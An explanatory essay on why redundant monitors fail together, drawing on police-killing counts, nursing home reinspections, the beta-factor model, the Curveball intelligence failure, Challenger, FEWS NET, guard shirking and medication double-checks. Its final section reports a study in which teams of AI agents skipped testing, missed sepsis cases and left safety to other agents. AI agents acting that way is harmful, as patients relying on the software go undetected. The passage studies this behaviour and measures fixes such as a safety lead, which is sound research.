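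The comparison also showed why the official statistics fell short. The deaths had certificates, but officials had classified nearly half of the matched cases as ordinary assaults, usually because the certificate did not mention the police. Among states with at least ten matched deaths, the misclassified share ranged from 18 percent in Washington to 100 percent in Oklahoma. A government could correct much of this by changing how coroners fill in death certificates, without creating another monitor.

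Researchers have since used journalists' and activists' lists to correct older statistics. *Fatal police violence by race and state in the USA, 1980–2019* (2021) estimates that death certificates missed 55.5 percent of deaths from police violence between 1980 and 2018, or about 17,100 of 30,800. The study's unofficial lists go back only to 2005, so its estimates for earlier decades depend on the assumption that the gaps in death certificates followed a similar pattern.

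### Repeat inspections of nursing homes

The federal Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services pays states to inspect nursing homes. Federal inspectors then repeat a small number of these inspections and compare the results. GAO's *Nursing Homes* (2008) examined 976 repeat inspections from fiscal years 2002 to 2007. In about 15 percent of them, federal inspectors found that the state had missed at least one serious deficiency, meaning one that had harmed residents or put them in immediate danger. In about 70 percent, the state had missed at least one lesser problem that could cause more than minimal harm. States most often missed poor care, such as failures to prevent pressure sores or to make sure residents ate and drank enough.

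The 15 percent is a share of inspections, not of deficiencies. A state team that found nine serious problems and missed one counts the same as a team that missed all ten, so we cannot use the figure as the miss rate in the detection formula. GAO also warned that the repeated inspections were not a representative sample, so the figure may not hold for nursing homes in general. For comparison, states cited about one in five homes for serious deficiencies in fiscal year 2007.

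We cannot use GAO's figures for capture-recapture either, because GAO counted only the deficiencies that federal inspectors found and states missed. Estimating what both missed would also require the number that both found and the number that only the state found. Some apparent misses may be federal false alarms or problems that arose between the two visits. CMS reduced the chance of new problems between visits by requiring the repeat inspection within 30 working days, although the law allows two months.

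The share of repeat inspections that found a serious deficiency the state had missed ranged from zero in seven states to at least a quarter in nine. Chance may explain some of the zeros, since the average state had only about 20 repeat inspections in six years. But federal inspectors also accompanied state teams on 4,023 other inspections and rated their work, and six of the nine states with the highest rates of missed deficiencies had below-average ratings for investigating problems and for judging the evidence. Poor training or skill is therefore a plausible explanation for the misses. In banking, where state and federal examiners also rate the same institutions differently, the usual explanation has more to do with leniency.

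CMS did not make full use of the comparison. Its regional offices had failed to enter many repeat inspections in the database, and headquarters did not know this until GAO looked. CMS also did not require the offices to check whether states had underrated the severity of problems they found.

GAO's *Nursing Homes* (2010) found some improvement in how often states missed or understated serious deficiencies, but could not tell whether it would last. According to HHS OIG (2022), the inspector general's office of the federal health department, some states did not always verify that nursing homes had corrected their deficiencies, and several were very late in investigating serious complaints. Many states now hire contractors to inspect homes, and a more recent HHS OIG audit warns of possible conflicts of interest because CMS uses some of the same contractors for the federal repeat inspections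 that check the states' work.

### What the shared cases are for

The two federal lists could be used to estimate how many killings were on neither only because 1,681 killings were on both, even though an efficiency review would have counted recording those deaths twice as wasted effort. If the Justice Department had instead assigned half of the country to BJS and the other half to the FBI, and each had found the same share of killings as before, together they would have recorded about 3,500 deaths instead of 5,324. Without duplicates, there would have been no sign that over half were missing.

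Besides finding extra cases, overlap therefore shows how much the monitors are missing. Even a poor monitor can help with this. The FBI list was less than half complete, yet it was enough to show that the BJS list was far from complete too.

Measuring how often states miss problems can cost much less than catching most of those problems, because federal inspectors need to reinspect only a random sample of nursing homes rather than most of them. CMS reinspected only about 1 percent of homes a year, which might have been enough for a good national estimate if it had chosen the homes at random.

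The monitors have to search separately and record who found what. If BJS had started from the FBI's list, every FBI case would have appeared on both lists, and the formula would have estimated BJS's missed cases at zero. Agencies can still share leads after each has made its own list.

### Testing the design of agencies

The comparisons of records do not show that two agencies detect more than a single agency would with the same total budget, because nobody tried giving one agency the combined budget. They also do not show whether better detection reduced deaths or improved care. Simply comparing places with different arrangements could be misleading, as a recent study of sheriffs and coroners shows.

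In nearly 150 US counties, the sheriff is also the coroner, so the person who commands the deputies also certifies how the people they kill died. Poblete-Cazenave (2026), in *Policing Police Violence*, checked which of about 24,000 police killings from 2000 to 2024 appeared in the FBI's records. Counties with a sheriff-coroner reported 45 percent of their killings, compared with 35 percent in counties where police have no role in certifying deaths. On those figures, combining the two offices appears to improve reporting.

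But the two groups of counties differ in many other ways, so Poblete-Cazenave compared killings close to either side of a county border. Those on the sheriff-coroner side were 15 to 19 percentage points less likely to appear in the FBI's records. Death certificates, which reach the federal government by a different route, showed no such gap. He also examined counties that had switched to a sheriff-coroner and found a larger drop in reporting. But only nine counties had switched, most of the killings were in one of them, and the result was statistically weak.

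The earlier *Strategic Bureaucratic Opacity* (Celislami, Kastoryano and Mastrobuoni, 2023) compared adjacent counties and found 46 percent more underreported killings where police can certify the cause of death. It concluded that the unreported killings are mostly recorded as homicides in undetermined circumstances, whereas Poblete-Cazenave found that sheriff-coroner counties mainly fail to report them at all. Both studies address independence by testing whether it matters that one official holds two offices, and neither compares a single national count with two.

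## When several monitors fail for the same reason

When a sheriff is also the coroner, one official's reluctance to report a killing can weaken two checks at once. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, which the International Atomic Energy Agency defines as multiple failures of components "from shared root causes." *Redundancy Killers* (Yellman 1998) distinguishes such failures from cascades, in which one part's failure causes another's. Two agencies that accept the same forged document have a common cause of failure. If one agency clears a company by mistake and another closes its own case as a result, that is a cascade. In both cases the misses are not independent, so multiplying the agencies' miss rates underestimates the chance that both will miss.

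### The beta-factor model

The nuclear industry did much of the early work on how large this error can be, beginning with a US reactor safety study in 1975, according to Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*. The most widely used method is the beta-factor model. It assumes that a fixed share of each part's failures, β, comes from causes that disable every part at once, and that the remaining failures are independent. If each of n monitors misses a share m of problems, the chance that all of them miss the same problem is approximately:

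β × m + ((1 − β) × m)ⁿ

Take the three payroll agencies, which each miss 40 of the 100 companies hiding wages, and suppose that a quarter of those misses have a common cause, such as forged pay slips that would fool anyone. Ten cheats then escape all three agencies because of the forgeries. Each agency misses another 30 for reasons of its own, and about 2.7 of these escape all three by coincidence. The joint miss rate is 12.7 percent, twice the 6.4 percent that independence would give. (The formula is an approximation meant for parts that seldom fail. An exact calculation gives 13.3 percent.)

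The next table shows the joint miss rate for different numbers of monitors, when each misses 40 percent of problems.

| Monitors | No shared misses | 10% shared | 25% shared | 50% shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 16% | 17.0% | 19.0% | 24.0% |
| 3 | 6.4% | 8.7% | 12.7% | 20.8% |
| 5 | 1.0% | 4.6% | 10.2% | 20.0% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 4.0% | 10.0% | 20.0% |

If agencies share a quarter of their misses, the joint miss rate never falls below 10 percent, however many agencies a government adds. Five agencies bring the rate most of the way down to 10 percent, and adding five more barely lowers it.

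Shared causes matter even more when the monitors are reliable. If two monitors each fail once in 10,000 times and are independent, they fail together once in 100 million times. If only 1 percent of their failures have a common cause, they fail together about once in a million times, which is a hundred times as often.

The floor on missed cases applies only to monitors that share the cause of failure. Lum and Ball's higher estimate of US police killings is consistent with a common cause for roughly two-fifths of the killings each federal list missed. If so, any number of similar lists combined would have included at most about 73 percent of the killings. The *Guardian*'s list, which was compiled from news reports, easily exceeded that limit.

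The model is crude because it assumes that a shared cause always disables every monitor. Forged pay slips might fool the tax office and the pension fund but not a labor inspectorate that interviews workers. More detailed models have separate shares for failures that affect two parts, three parts and so on, but they require more data, and engineers often lack enough to calculate even β. The safety standard IEC 61508 therefore provides a checklist about how a system is designed and run, and a method for converting experts' scored answers into an estimate of β.

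### Why independence is usually an assumption

Downer (2009), in *When Failure is an Option*, explains why measurement is so difficult in aviation. The US Federal Aviation Administration requires that a safety-critical part of an airliner fail no more than once in a billion hours of use, which is more than 100,000 years. Nobody can run a test that long. Manufacturers can test each of two redundant parts for a much shorter time and multiply the failure rates, but this works only if the parts fail independently. To measure this independence, engineers would have to run the parts together until both failed at once, which could take as long as the test they were trying to avoid.

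Manufacturers try to make redundant parts fail independently by designing them differently. Some give separate teams the same task and hope for different designs, but engineers with similar training and instructions tend to produce similar designs. Others require the teams to work differently, for instance by using different programming languages, but whoever decides which differences matter may overlook one. Even very different designs can depend on the same assumptions about normal conditions. If engineers build every engine to withstand a four-pound bird, a 20-pound swan will be a problem for all the engines. According to Downer, experiments suggest that differently designed parts are safer than identical ones, but less safe than fully independent parts would be.

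In 1982 a British Airways 747 flew through volcanic ash over the Indian Ocean and lost power in all four engines until it glided out of the cloud. The aviation industry had thought such a failure so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat any sign of one as an instrument fault. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, mentions another pilot who decided that his three engines could not all be failing because the odds were one in a million. People who wrongly assume that failures are independent may therefore also misread the evidence that they are not. Officials could likewise take agreement between agencies as strong confirmation when the agencies have only repeated the same mistake.

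Airliners are nevertheless about as safe as regulators predict. Downer attributes this less to the calculations than to long experience, because regulators know how earlier aircraft performed and require new ones to resemble them closely. A government that sets up monitors for a new kind of problem has no such record to rely on.

A government has one advantage over aircraft engineers, because inspectors' misses are common enough to count. But the cases that every inspector missed are hard to identify. A third list can help, as it does with killings. A government could also plant test cases by sending each of the three payroll agencies the same few hundred sets of fake records, some with a hidden fraud, and counting how often all three miss the same fraud. With 300 frauds, a joint miss rate of 12.7 percent would be easy to tell apart from one of 6.4 percent.

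### One informant and several intelligence agencies

In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies jointly reported, with high confidence, that Iraq had biological weapons. After the invasion, investigators concluded that Iraq had probably destroyed them in 1991 and 1992. This was a false alarm, and common causes affect false alarms as well as misses. When all three payroll agencies must agree, they falsely accuse about one honest company if their false alarms are independent, and about 124 if a quarter of the false alarms have a common cause.

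Most of the case that Iraq had biological weapons came from one man. According to the National Security Archive, he appeared in a German refugee center in 1999 and approached German intelligence. The Americans gave him the code name Curveball. He described himself as a chemical engineer and said that Iraq was making biological agents in mobile laboratories. The Germans would not let American officers question him, but they passed his claims to the US Defense Intelligence Agency, which sent almost 100 reports to the other agencies. The Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a 'Curveball'* reports that a presidential commission later investigated the error and found that the "primary reason" for it was the agencies' reliance on Curveball and their failure to scrutinize him.

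Someone could have checked him at several points. The Defense Intelligence Agency's officers saw themselves as a conduit and left the checking to analysts. The CIA's analysts found his account detailed and technically plausible. It was, but a well-informed liar could have given the same account. The analysts also learned that his German handlers had described him as "out of control," but the CIA did not tell analysts at other agencies, who therefore had his claims without the main grounds for doubting them.

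Policymakers could not easily see how much depended on him, because the agencies attributed their finding to several sources. There were three others, but each had supplied a single report. The Defense Intelligence Agency had declared one of them a fabricator in May 2002 but neglected to withdraw his report, so analysts used it again that summer. Another took back his story in 2003.

The agencies were also all determined not to be deceived again, having badly underestimated Iraq's weapons programs before the 1991 Gulf War. When satellite images showed a wall across the route that Curveball said the mobile laboratories used, analysts suggested that Iraq had built it to mislead the satellites. They might have explained away a truthful second informant in the same way. The Los Angeles Times reports that Curveball even influenced assessments on subjects where he claimed no inside knowledge.

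A dispute in the same report went differently. Iraq had tried to buy thousands of aluminum tubes, and the CIA believed they were for centrifuges to enrich uranium. The Department of Energy, which runs the US nuclear weapons laboratories, had its own centrifuge experts, who argued that the tubes were too narrow and their walls too thick, and that Iraq probably wanted them for something else. The State Department's intelligence bureau agreed. They were right, as the tubes were most likely for rockets.

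The Department of Energy still concluded that Iraq was restarting its nuclear program, partly because of reports that it was seeking uranium from Niger. Those reports were based on forged documents. The department's engineers could examine the specifications of a tube for themselves, but their expertise was of little use in detecting a false report from abroad. As soon as international nuclear inspectors received copies of the documents, they recognized the forgeries by errors such as a meeting dated to the wrong day of the week. By then the CIA had had access to the documents for months but had not examined them properly.

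### NASA's safety units

Three bodies monitored the safety of the space shuttle. Offices for safety, reliability and quality assurance checked the work of NASA's engineers, and a crew safety panel considered hazards to the astronauts. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which Congress created after a launch-pad fire killed three astronauts in 1967, reviewed NASA from outside. None of them got the flights stopped over the damage to the rocket seals before the loss of *Challenger*.

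The sociologist Diane Vaughan, in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, uses the decision to launch Challenger to dispute the idea that organizations misbehave because someone calculates that they will benefit. Her research on NASA's safety system found that the monitors' ties to the agency weakened it. The internal units depended on NASA for their staff, budgets and authority. At the center in charge of the boosters, the quality office reported to the director whose engineers it was checking, and NASA had been cutting the office's staff. The crew safety panel ceased to exist in 1981. The outside panel had more freedom, but NASA's administrator appointed its members, and they relied on NASA for most of their information about the shuttle.

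The remaining monitors therefore learned about the seals from the same engineers and managers, who had gradually come to regard the damage as normal. Another safety office with the same source would probably have reached the same view. Penalties for missing a hazard might not have helped either, because the staff did not believe they were ignoring one. On the evening before the launch, nobody thought to invite the safety staff to the conference call in which the contractor's engineers argued for a delay.

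Vaughan's explanation is compatible with Heimann's, which concerns how many levels of management a warning had to pass through. Neither explanation can establish from one accident how often a more independent unit would have caught what these units missed.

The seals had a similar weakness. Each joint had a second rubber ring behind the first, and Downer notes that NASA had confidence in the joint because no failure had ever breached both. But both rings were in the same joint, and the cold on the morning of the launch stiffened both.

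### The loss of a famine monitor

A shared input can also disappear. After the Ethiopian famine of 1984, the US government set up the Famine Early Warning Systems Network, or FEWS NET, which used satellite images, crop reports and market prices to predict hunger up to nine months ahead. It covered nearly 30 countries, and the US aid agency, USAID, funded it. The Trump administration's freeze on foreign aid took it offline on 30 January 2025, according to *USAID-funded famine early warning system goes offline due to aid freeze* (Chase-Lubitz, 2025), published the same day.

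FEWS NET appeared to have several backups. The Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC), a coalition of UN agencies, charities and governments, also rates how severe hunger is in each district. The UN's World Food Programme publishes its own data, and many countries have national drought monitors. How well these could replace FEWS NET depended on how much they had in common with it.

The FEWS NET and IPC ratings were certainly not copies of each other. *A monthly sub-national Harmonized Food Insecurity Dataset for comprehensive analysis* (Machefer, Ronco and colleagues, 2025) compared 12,618 cases in 22 countries where both had rated the same area for the same month. Both used the same five-level scale and the same protocols, and the correlation between their ratings was 0.61. FEWS NET's ratings tended to be lower, and where the IPC rated an area at level 2, FEWS NET was as likely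 to rate it at level 1 as at level 2. These figures don't show how often both missed a crisis, because nobody has a third, correct rating to compare them with, and two good monitors would often agree simply because both were right.

Some of the disagreement probably comes from real differences between the organizations. Simons (2025), in *Our interconnected humanitarian data and analysis ecosystem*, explains that the IPC relies heavily on UN-led surveys, while FEWS NET used more satellite data. National governments take part in the IPC's work, whereas FEWS NET answered to USAID. A government that wanted to hide a famine would therefore have had more influence over the IPC than over FEWS NET.

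But the two shared important inputs. Both draw on the World Food Programme's household interviews, according to the Center for Global Development's *The Coming Humanitarian Data Drought*. Many other monitoring systems use a rainfall dataset from a California research center founded to support FEWS NET. In *Kenya relies on USAid famine warning system*, Njeru (2025) expected the shutdown to leave the country short of the money and technical skill needed for timely forecasts.

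The aid freeze also hurt the IPC through its partner organizations. The IPC collects no data itself, according to Devex's *Food aid cuts leave behind a trail of hunger and uncertainty*, and depends on these partners for surveys. Many of them had lost US money. Devex's *Will the world's next famine go unseen?* reports that the IPC did not rely on USAID funding, although Pearls and Irritations' *Humanitarian data drought* says it used to receive some. Either way, a single decision in Washington closed one famine monitor and reduced the information available to its main alternative.

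The World Food Programme conducted 800,000 interviews in 2025, down from 1.1 million the year before. The number of its offices that monitored hunger in real time fell from 35 in 2022 to 18. In Sudan, where there was already famine, aid organizations carried out fewer than half of the child malnutrition surveys planned for 2025. These losses were harder to notice than the shutdown of the FEWS NET website, because the agencies went on reporting the major crises much as before. The Center for Global Development says that nobody now monitors some areas that seemed less vulnerable, so a new local crisis there could go unseen.

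The remaining monitors kept working, and FEWS NET came back after about six months, but restarting it was slow. By March 2025 the contractor that ran it had laid off more than 60 percent of its US staff, and when the website returned, FEWS NET said that full coverage was still some months away. KVIA reported that the IPC could not quickly take over FEWS NET's work in the meantime, partly because volunteers carry out the IPC's country analyses, while FEWS NET had full-time staff.

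Having monitors under separate control proved more useful in 2026. That summer FEWS NET stopped reporting on Somalia, Afghanistan and Yemen, three countries where the Trump administration had cut aid. According to NPR's *Whatever happened to the U.S. famine alert system that Trump shut down* (2026), the State Department said that coverage had always varied with needs, priorities and costs, and promised to resume it in September. UN agencies did not need the State Department's permission to report on those countries, and late in the year FAO's *El Niño adds new hunger hotspots* still listed Somalia and Yemen among the places of highest concern.

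### What makes monitors different, and what it costs

Separate data are probably the most important thing for monitors to have, because good methods and well-trained staff help little when agencies all start from the same false report. Separate data can also be the hardest thing to get. There may have been no second informant who could have confirmed or refuted Curveball's story. Hunger surveys, at least, can be bought. The World Food Programme spends about $30 million a year on all its data collection, so a second set of surveys on that scale might cost about the same. That is a lot for an agency losing its funding, but total humanitarian spending is hundreds of times larger.

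Budget cuts push agencies in the opposite direction. The Center for Global Development recommends that humanitarian agencies share crisis data in real time and pool their data experts. This would help them do more with less money, and it may well be the best they can do. But sharing data and experts, like using the same AI model, would also give them more ways to fail together.

Using a different method can be cheaper than collecting a second set of the same data. Some aircraft measure altitude by air pressure, radar and satellite positioning, since conditions that disturb one instrument may not affect the others. The drawback is that someone has to investigate when the results differ. If the IPC rates a district at level 2 and FEWS NET rates it at level 1, one of them may have missed something, or they may be measuring different things. An agency may also have to accept a method worse than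 the one already in use, though even a poor monitor can help if it misses different things.

Using different people for the same job can cost very little. On one three-engine airliner, the same mechanics serviced all three engines and left the same seals out of each, so all three leaked oil in flight. Airlines that fly twin-engine planes across wide oceans must now have different people do the same maintenance job on each engine, which takes only some extra scheduling and perhaps another mechanic. Employing people with different training costs more. The Department of Energy could challenge the CIA about the tubes because it already employed centrifuge experts for other purposes, and few governments would pay for such a staff just to have a second opinion.

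Separate funding protects a monitor when another's sponsor withdraws, but each organization then has its own overheads, and a sponsor with little money may have to rely on volunteers. The IPC had several backers and still lost surveys when the United States stopped paying the charities that conducted them, so a government trying to keep two monitors financially separate would also have to look at who pays their suppliers. Separate budgets do little good if both monitors report to the same political superior, who can overrule them together.

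These costs can still compare well with the cost of another agency. When the three payroll agencies share a quarter of their misses, 12.7 percent of cheats escape all three. Adding a fourth agency of the same kind would reduce this to 10.8 percent. Keeping three agencies but reducing the shared portion to a tenth, perhaps by sending the labor inspectors to interview workers instead of reading the same pay slips, would reduce it to 8.7 percent.

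## When each monitor relies on the others to look

Agencies with separate data, methods and budgets can still all miss the same problem if each looks less hard because others are looking too. The detection formula does not account for this shirking, which doesn't require anyone to be lazy. A labor inspector with more companies than she can visit may sensibly skip those that the tax office audits every year. Psychologists have studied the same tendency in small groups since the 1960s and call it social loafing or diffusion of responsibility.

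### How more guards could mean less security

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, experts urged Congress to station more guards at US nuclear facilities. Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that this could backfire, for three reasons. Any new guard might be working for the attackers, and one insider could be enough to defeat the whole force (a common-cause failure). If one recruit in 100 is an insider, a force of five has a 5 percent chance of including at least one, and a force of 20 has an 18 percent chance. Managers who feel well protected may also overcompensate by taking on more risk, for instance by running more dangerous facilities. Finally, guards who know they have plenty of colleagues may shirk.

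Bunn (2004) reworked Sagan's numerical example of shirking in a reply, *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*. One guard is 75 percent effective, and each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Two guards are each 60 percent effective. They both fail 16 percent of the time (0.4 × 0.4), so the force is 84 percent effective. Three guards are each 45 percent effective and together 83 percent effective. Each further guard makes the force less effective, and with six guards, each guard's effectiveness is zero.

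Bunn pointed out that the collapse depends on each new guard subtracting a fixed amount from everyone's effectiveness. If each new guard instead multiplies it by 0.85, a guard's contribution shrinks but never reaches zero. The next table shows the effectiveness of the whole force under Sagan's assumption and under two of Bunn's.

| Guards | Subtract 15 points | Multiply by 0.85 | Multiply by 0.95 |
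|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |
| 10 | 0% | 85% | nearly 100% |
| 15 | 0% | 70% | nearly 100% |

With a multiplier of 0.85, Sagan's warning still applies in a milder form, because a force of about five guards is the most effective and 15 guards are worse than one. With a multiplier of 0.95, the warning hardly matters, since even 50 guards would be about 96 percent effective.

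No public data showed which curve was right, and Bunn thought the answer might vary with the facility and its culture. He found multiplication more plausible because many facilities employ large numbers of guards, so the people who run them evidently don't expect effectiveness to vanish after a handful. That is weak evidence, since Sagan's complaint was that managers add guards without thinking through the effect.

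Guards may also be more effective in larger groups. Some at US nuclear power plants had said they would probably run from an attack because they were hopelessly outgunned, and a larger force might stand and fight. A larger force could also require that nobody perform a critical task alone, which would limit what an insider can do. In another of Bunn's examples, a single guard is 10 percent effective, but each additional guard, up to the tenth, makes every guard a fifth more effective, so nine guards together are 99 percent effective. Similarly, an inspector who would hesitate to be the only one accusing a powerful company might speak up if another agency had seen the same thing.

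In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated Sagan's three mechanisms, separately and together. In the simulation, two facilities need ten guards between them but have eight. Managers notice the shortfall after a delay and hire more. Guards begin to shirk once there are more than ten. With 12, each is 70 percent as effective as before, and with 20 or more, each is 55 percent as effective. On those figures, 12 guards do the work of 8.4, and it takes about 17 to do the work of ten.

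Ghaffarzadegan found that shirking alone wastes guards but does not make security backfire, because managers eventually hire enough of them. This result depends on the assumption that effectiveness levels off above zero, and Sagan's and Bunn's examples differ on that point. The insider threat made security backfire, and shirking made it worse. To make up for the lost effort, managers hired guards faster than they could supervise them, which gave attackers more chances to infiltrate. Overcompensation alone did not make security backfire, but it used up any spare security on new risks.

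### The incentive to leave it to others

These models assume a loss of effort without explaining it. The volunteer's dilemma, a game the sociologist Andreas Diekmann described in 1985, shows how the loss can arise among agencies that all want the problem found.

Suppose any one of n agencies can expose a fraud by looking for it. Looking costs an agency C, and exposure is worth V to every agency, whichever one looked. An agency on its own will look whenever V is greater than C. When there are several, each would rather another looked.

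If the agencies are alike and cannot coordinate, each will look only some of the time. Let q be the chance that an agency does not look. An agency that looks gets V − C for certain. One that does not look gets V unless all the others are idle too, so on average it gets V × (1 − qⁿ⁻¹). An agency will be willing to do either only if the two amounts are equal, which means that qⁿ⁻¹ = C/V. The chance that nobody looks is then:

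qⁿ = (C/V)^(n/(n−1))

If looking costs 20 percent of what exposure is worth, a single agency always looks. With two agencies, the chance that neither looks is 4 percent. With three, the chance that none looks is about 9 percent, and it approaches 20 percent as the number grows. On average, between 1.6 and 1.7 agencies look whether there are two or ten, so adding agencies beyond the second produces almost no extra looking.

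Agencies that sometimes miss things have more reason to keep looking, because they cannot count on each other to succeed. Each of the payroll agencies catches 60 percent of the cheats it looks for. If two agencies look, each is the only one to catch the cheat in 24 percent of cases (0.6 × 0.4). That exceeds the 20 percent cost of looking, so both look every time. If three look, each is the only one to catch the cheat in just 9.6 percent of cases, so all three look less often, until looking is worth its cost again.

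| Agencies | How often each looks, if looking always succeeds | Chance that nobody looks | How often each looks, if looking succeeds 60% of the time | Cheats that every agency misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 40% |
| 2 | 80% | 4% | 100% | 16% |
| 3 | 55% | 9% | 70% | 19% |
| 5 | 33% | 13% | 40% | 25% |
| 10 | 16% | 17% | 19% | 30% |

Two payroll agencies are therefore much better than one, but adding a third makes detection slightly worse. Without shirking, the third would have cut missed cases from 16 percent to 6.4 percent.

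The agencies could avoid this by agreeing that two of them will always look and the third need not. The game also leaves out the credit an agency gets for its own discoveries. An agency may look harder when it competes with others for money and praise, as defenders of rival bureaus have long hoped.

Legislators who oversee agencies are also tempted to rely on each other to look. Gailmard's *Multiple Principals and Oversight of Bureaucratic Policy-Making* models several legislative overseers who can each pay to audit an agency's project, when what one of them learns leaks to the rest. At some audit costs, they audit less than would be best for them as a group.

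Agencies may also disagree about whether a problem is worth finding. In Ting's model, a political principal decides how many agencies to assign to a task, and the agencies have their own policy preferences and choose how hard to work. A second agency can help the principal when the agencies' preferences differ from hers. It helps less when even one agency has preferences close to hers, and free-riding can make several agencies less effective than one.

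A labor inspectorate that cares about wage fraud will work hard if it knows that nobody else will. If the minister assigns the tax office the same task, the inspectorate can leave some of the work to that office, and total effort may fall. If neither agency cares much about wage fraud, there is less effort to lose, and adding a second agency gives another chance that one of them will act.

Ting also found that a principal who can terminate an agency's jurisdiction may not need a second agency, presumably because the threat disciplines the first. The threat is probably less useful against a monitor, because a minister who receives no reports of wage fraud cannot easily tell whether the inspectorate is idle or the companies are honest.

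### Two people on one task

Psychologists have measured how much less people check when they believe someone else is checking too. *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, by Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, reports an experiment in which 36 people operated a simulated chemical plant. One of their three tasks was to check an automatic controller's 144 decisions against the raw data. On average, those who worked alone fully checked 112 decisions, while those who believed a partner was checking the same decisions fully checked 85.

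The average pair checked 125 different decisions between them, which was not significantly more than the 112 that people checked alone. Cymek and colleagues concluded that shirking had canceled the benefit of a second person. But the experiment had so few participants that it could easily have failed to confirm a real gain of 13 decisions. The controller also never made a mistake, so the experiment measured checking but not the detection of errors.

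In *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), people who shared a monitoring task and had been told that only the team's performance would count found 25 percent fewer failures than people who worked alone. Even together, the two partners did no better than one person. Participants who had a partner but expected feedback on their own performance worked about as hard as people who were alone, and their teams found more failures.

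The harm from such shirking depends on how good the monitors are. If two independent monitors each lose a quarter of their detection probability, they do worse together than one monitor working alone at full effort only if that monitor would catch more than about 89 percent of problems. Two payroll agencies that each slipped from 60 percent to 45 percent would still catch 70 percent of cheats between them. But the second agency would add ten percentage points instead of 24, which might no longer justify its cost.

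Whether people shirk seems to depend on what they can see of each other's work. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, had people search simulated mammograms for a hidden letter E, which appeared in a tenth of the images. Some worked alone, and others believed they were the first or second of two inspectors. When the inspectors could not see each other's results, they searched as long and as thoroughly as people working alone. Pairs found 71 percent of the targets and individuals found 40 percent, so the pairs did slightly better than the formula for independent inspectors predicts. They also made nearly twice as many false alarms.

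In a second experiment, the second inspectors saw marks that supposedly came from the first. The marks were perfect for three-quarters of the session and then stopped, as if the first inspector had grown tired. The second inspectors spent seven seconds on each image, compared with nine for the first inspectors, who knew that somebody would see their work. The second inspectors still found about as many of the unmarked targets as people working alone did, so their shorter searches did little measurable harm.

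Earlier experiments had found more shirking. In one, people who checked a document after a highly reliable colleague spent less time on it and missed more errors, but they did not slacken after an unreliable colleague. In another, second inspectors who were also doing other tasks cut their checking substantially when they could see a reliable partner's ratings. Cymek suspects that the heavier workload explains the difference from the mammogram task. If so, overlapping agencies may be especially prone to shirking. A tax office has many duties besides looking for wage fraud, and it may drop the search for wage fraud first if it knows the labor inspectorate is good at finding it.

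### Double-checked medication

Hospitals often require a second nurse to check a drug before a patient receives it. For *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2020) had observers watch 298 nurses give 5,140 doses on nine wards of a children's hospital. A reviewer who did not know which doses had been double-checked then compared the observations with the patients' records to find errors.

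Hospital policy required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses double-checked almost all of them, but only 36 of the checks, or 1 percent of those required, were independent. In 92.5 percent of cases the first nurse had shared information that could influence the second, such as the dose she had worked out. In the other 6.5 percent the check was incomplete or missing. Westbrook and colleagues found no significant link between these required double-checks and fewer errors.

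The study therefore provides little evidence about independent checks, because it included too few of them to test. It also doesn't prove that the usual kind is useless. The odds of an error were 11 percent lower with a double-check, with an uncertainty range from 35 percent lower to 21 percent higher. The study also can't distinguish shirking from suggestion, because a nurse who has just heard the answer may repeat it even if she is trying hard.

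Double-checking was optional for another 1,577 doses, and nurses chose to do it for about a quarter of them. The odds of an error were 29 percent lower for the double-checked doses, and the errors that did occur were potentially less severe. Nurses may pay more attention to a check they think is necessary. But they did not choose at random, and the more careful nurses may have asked for more checks.

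*Oncology nurses‘ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites an older comparison that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medications with double-checking and 2.98 without. If the check caused the whole difference, the second nurse prevented 29 percent of the errors. Westbrook's double-checks averaged 6.4 minutes each, and at that rate preventing one error would take about 124 hours of checking.

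This evidence has the same gap as the children's hospital study. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* describes a systematic review that found too little evidence to say whether double-checking reduces errors. Most of the studies in the review had not established whether the checks were independent. Hospital records don't show this either, because two signatures look the same whether the second nurse calculated the dose or merely agreed with it. The same could be true when two agencies certify a company's accounts.

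### Teams of AI agents

Diffusion of responsibility also appears among AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks with software tools. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, gave the same assignments to single agents and to teams in which every agent ran on the same model. In each team, a manager agent divided the work into eight parts, and eight programmer agents did one part each.

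One assignment was to write software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. It was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost per patient below $1,000. Meeting both targets was impossible with the patients in the test, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models in the study, the sepsis detection rate was 59 percentage points lower for software written by teams than for software written by single agents. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and five points or less for the two weakest.

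Agents in teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished software on real data, to notice that it was missing sick patients, and to fix the problem once they had noticed it. Some treated the problem as another agent's responsibility. Across the five models, differences in testing, noticing and fixing accounted for 84 percent of the gap between single agents and teams. Srinivasan and colleagues observed these behaviors without assigning them at random, so the 84 percent does not establish that they caused the gap. In another task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the same behaviors accounted for only 16 percent of the gap.

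Having agents review each other's work did not reliably close the gap, even when they were told to look for safety problems. Neither did giving them a group chat or telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system.

Naming one programmer as safety lead worked better. The lead was responsible for the safety of the whole system and could change any part of it. In the sepsis assignment, this raised the share of cases caught by 26 percentage points on average, about as much as replacing the team with a single agent. But it had no effect for one of the weaker models, and it added less than two points in the news assignment. The most reliable arrangement was a safety lead plus a safety specification that the manager wrote before dividing the work. It added 32 points in the sepsis assignment and closed about two-thirds of the gap in the news assignment.

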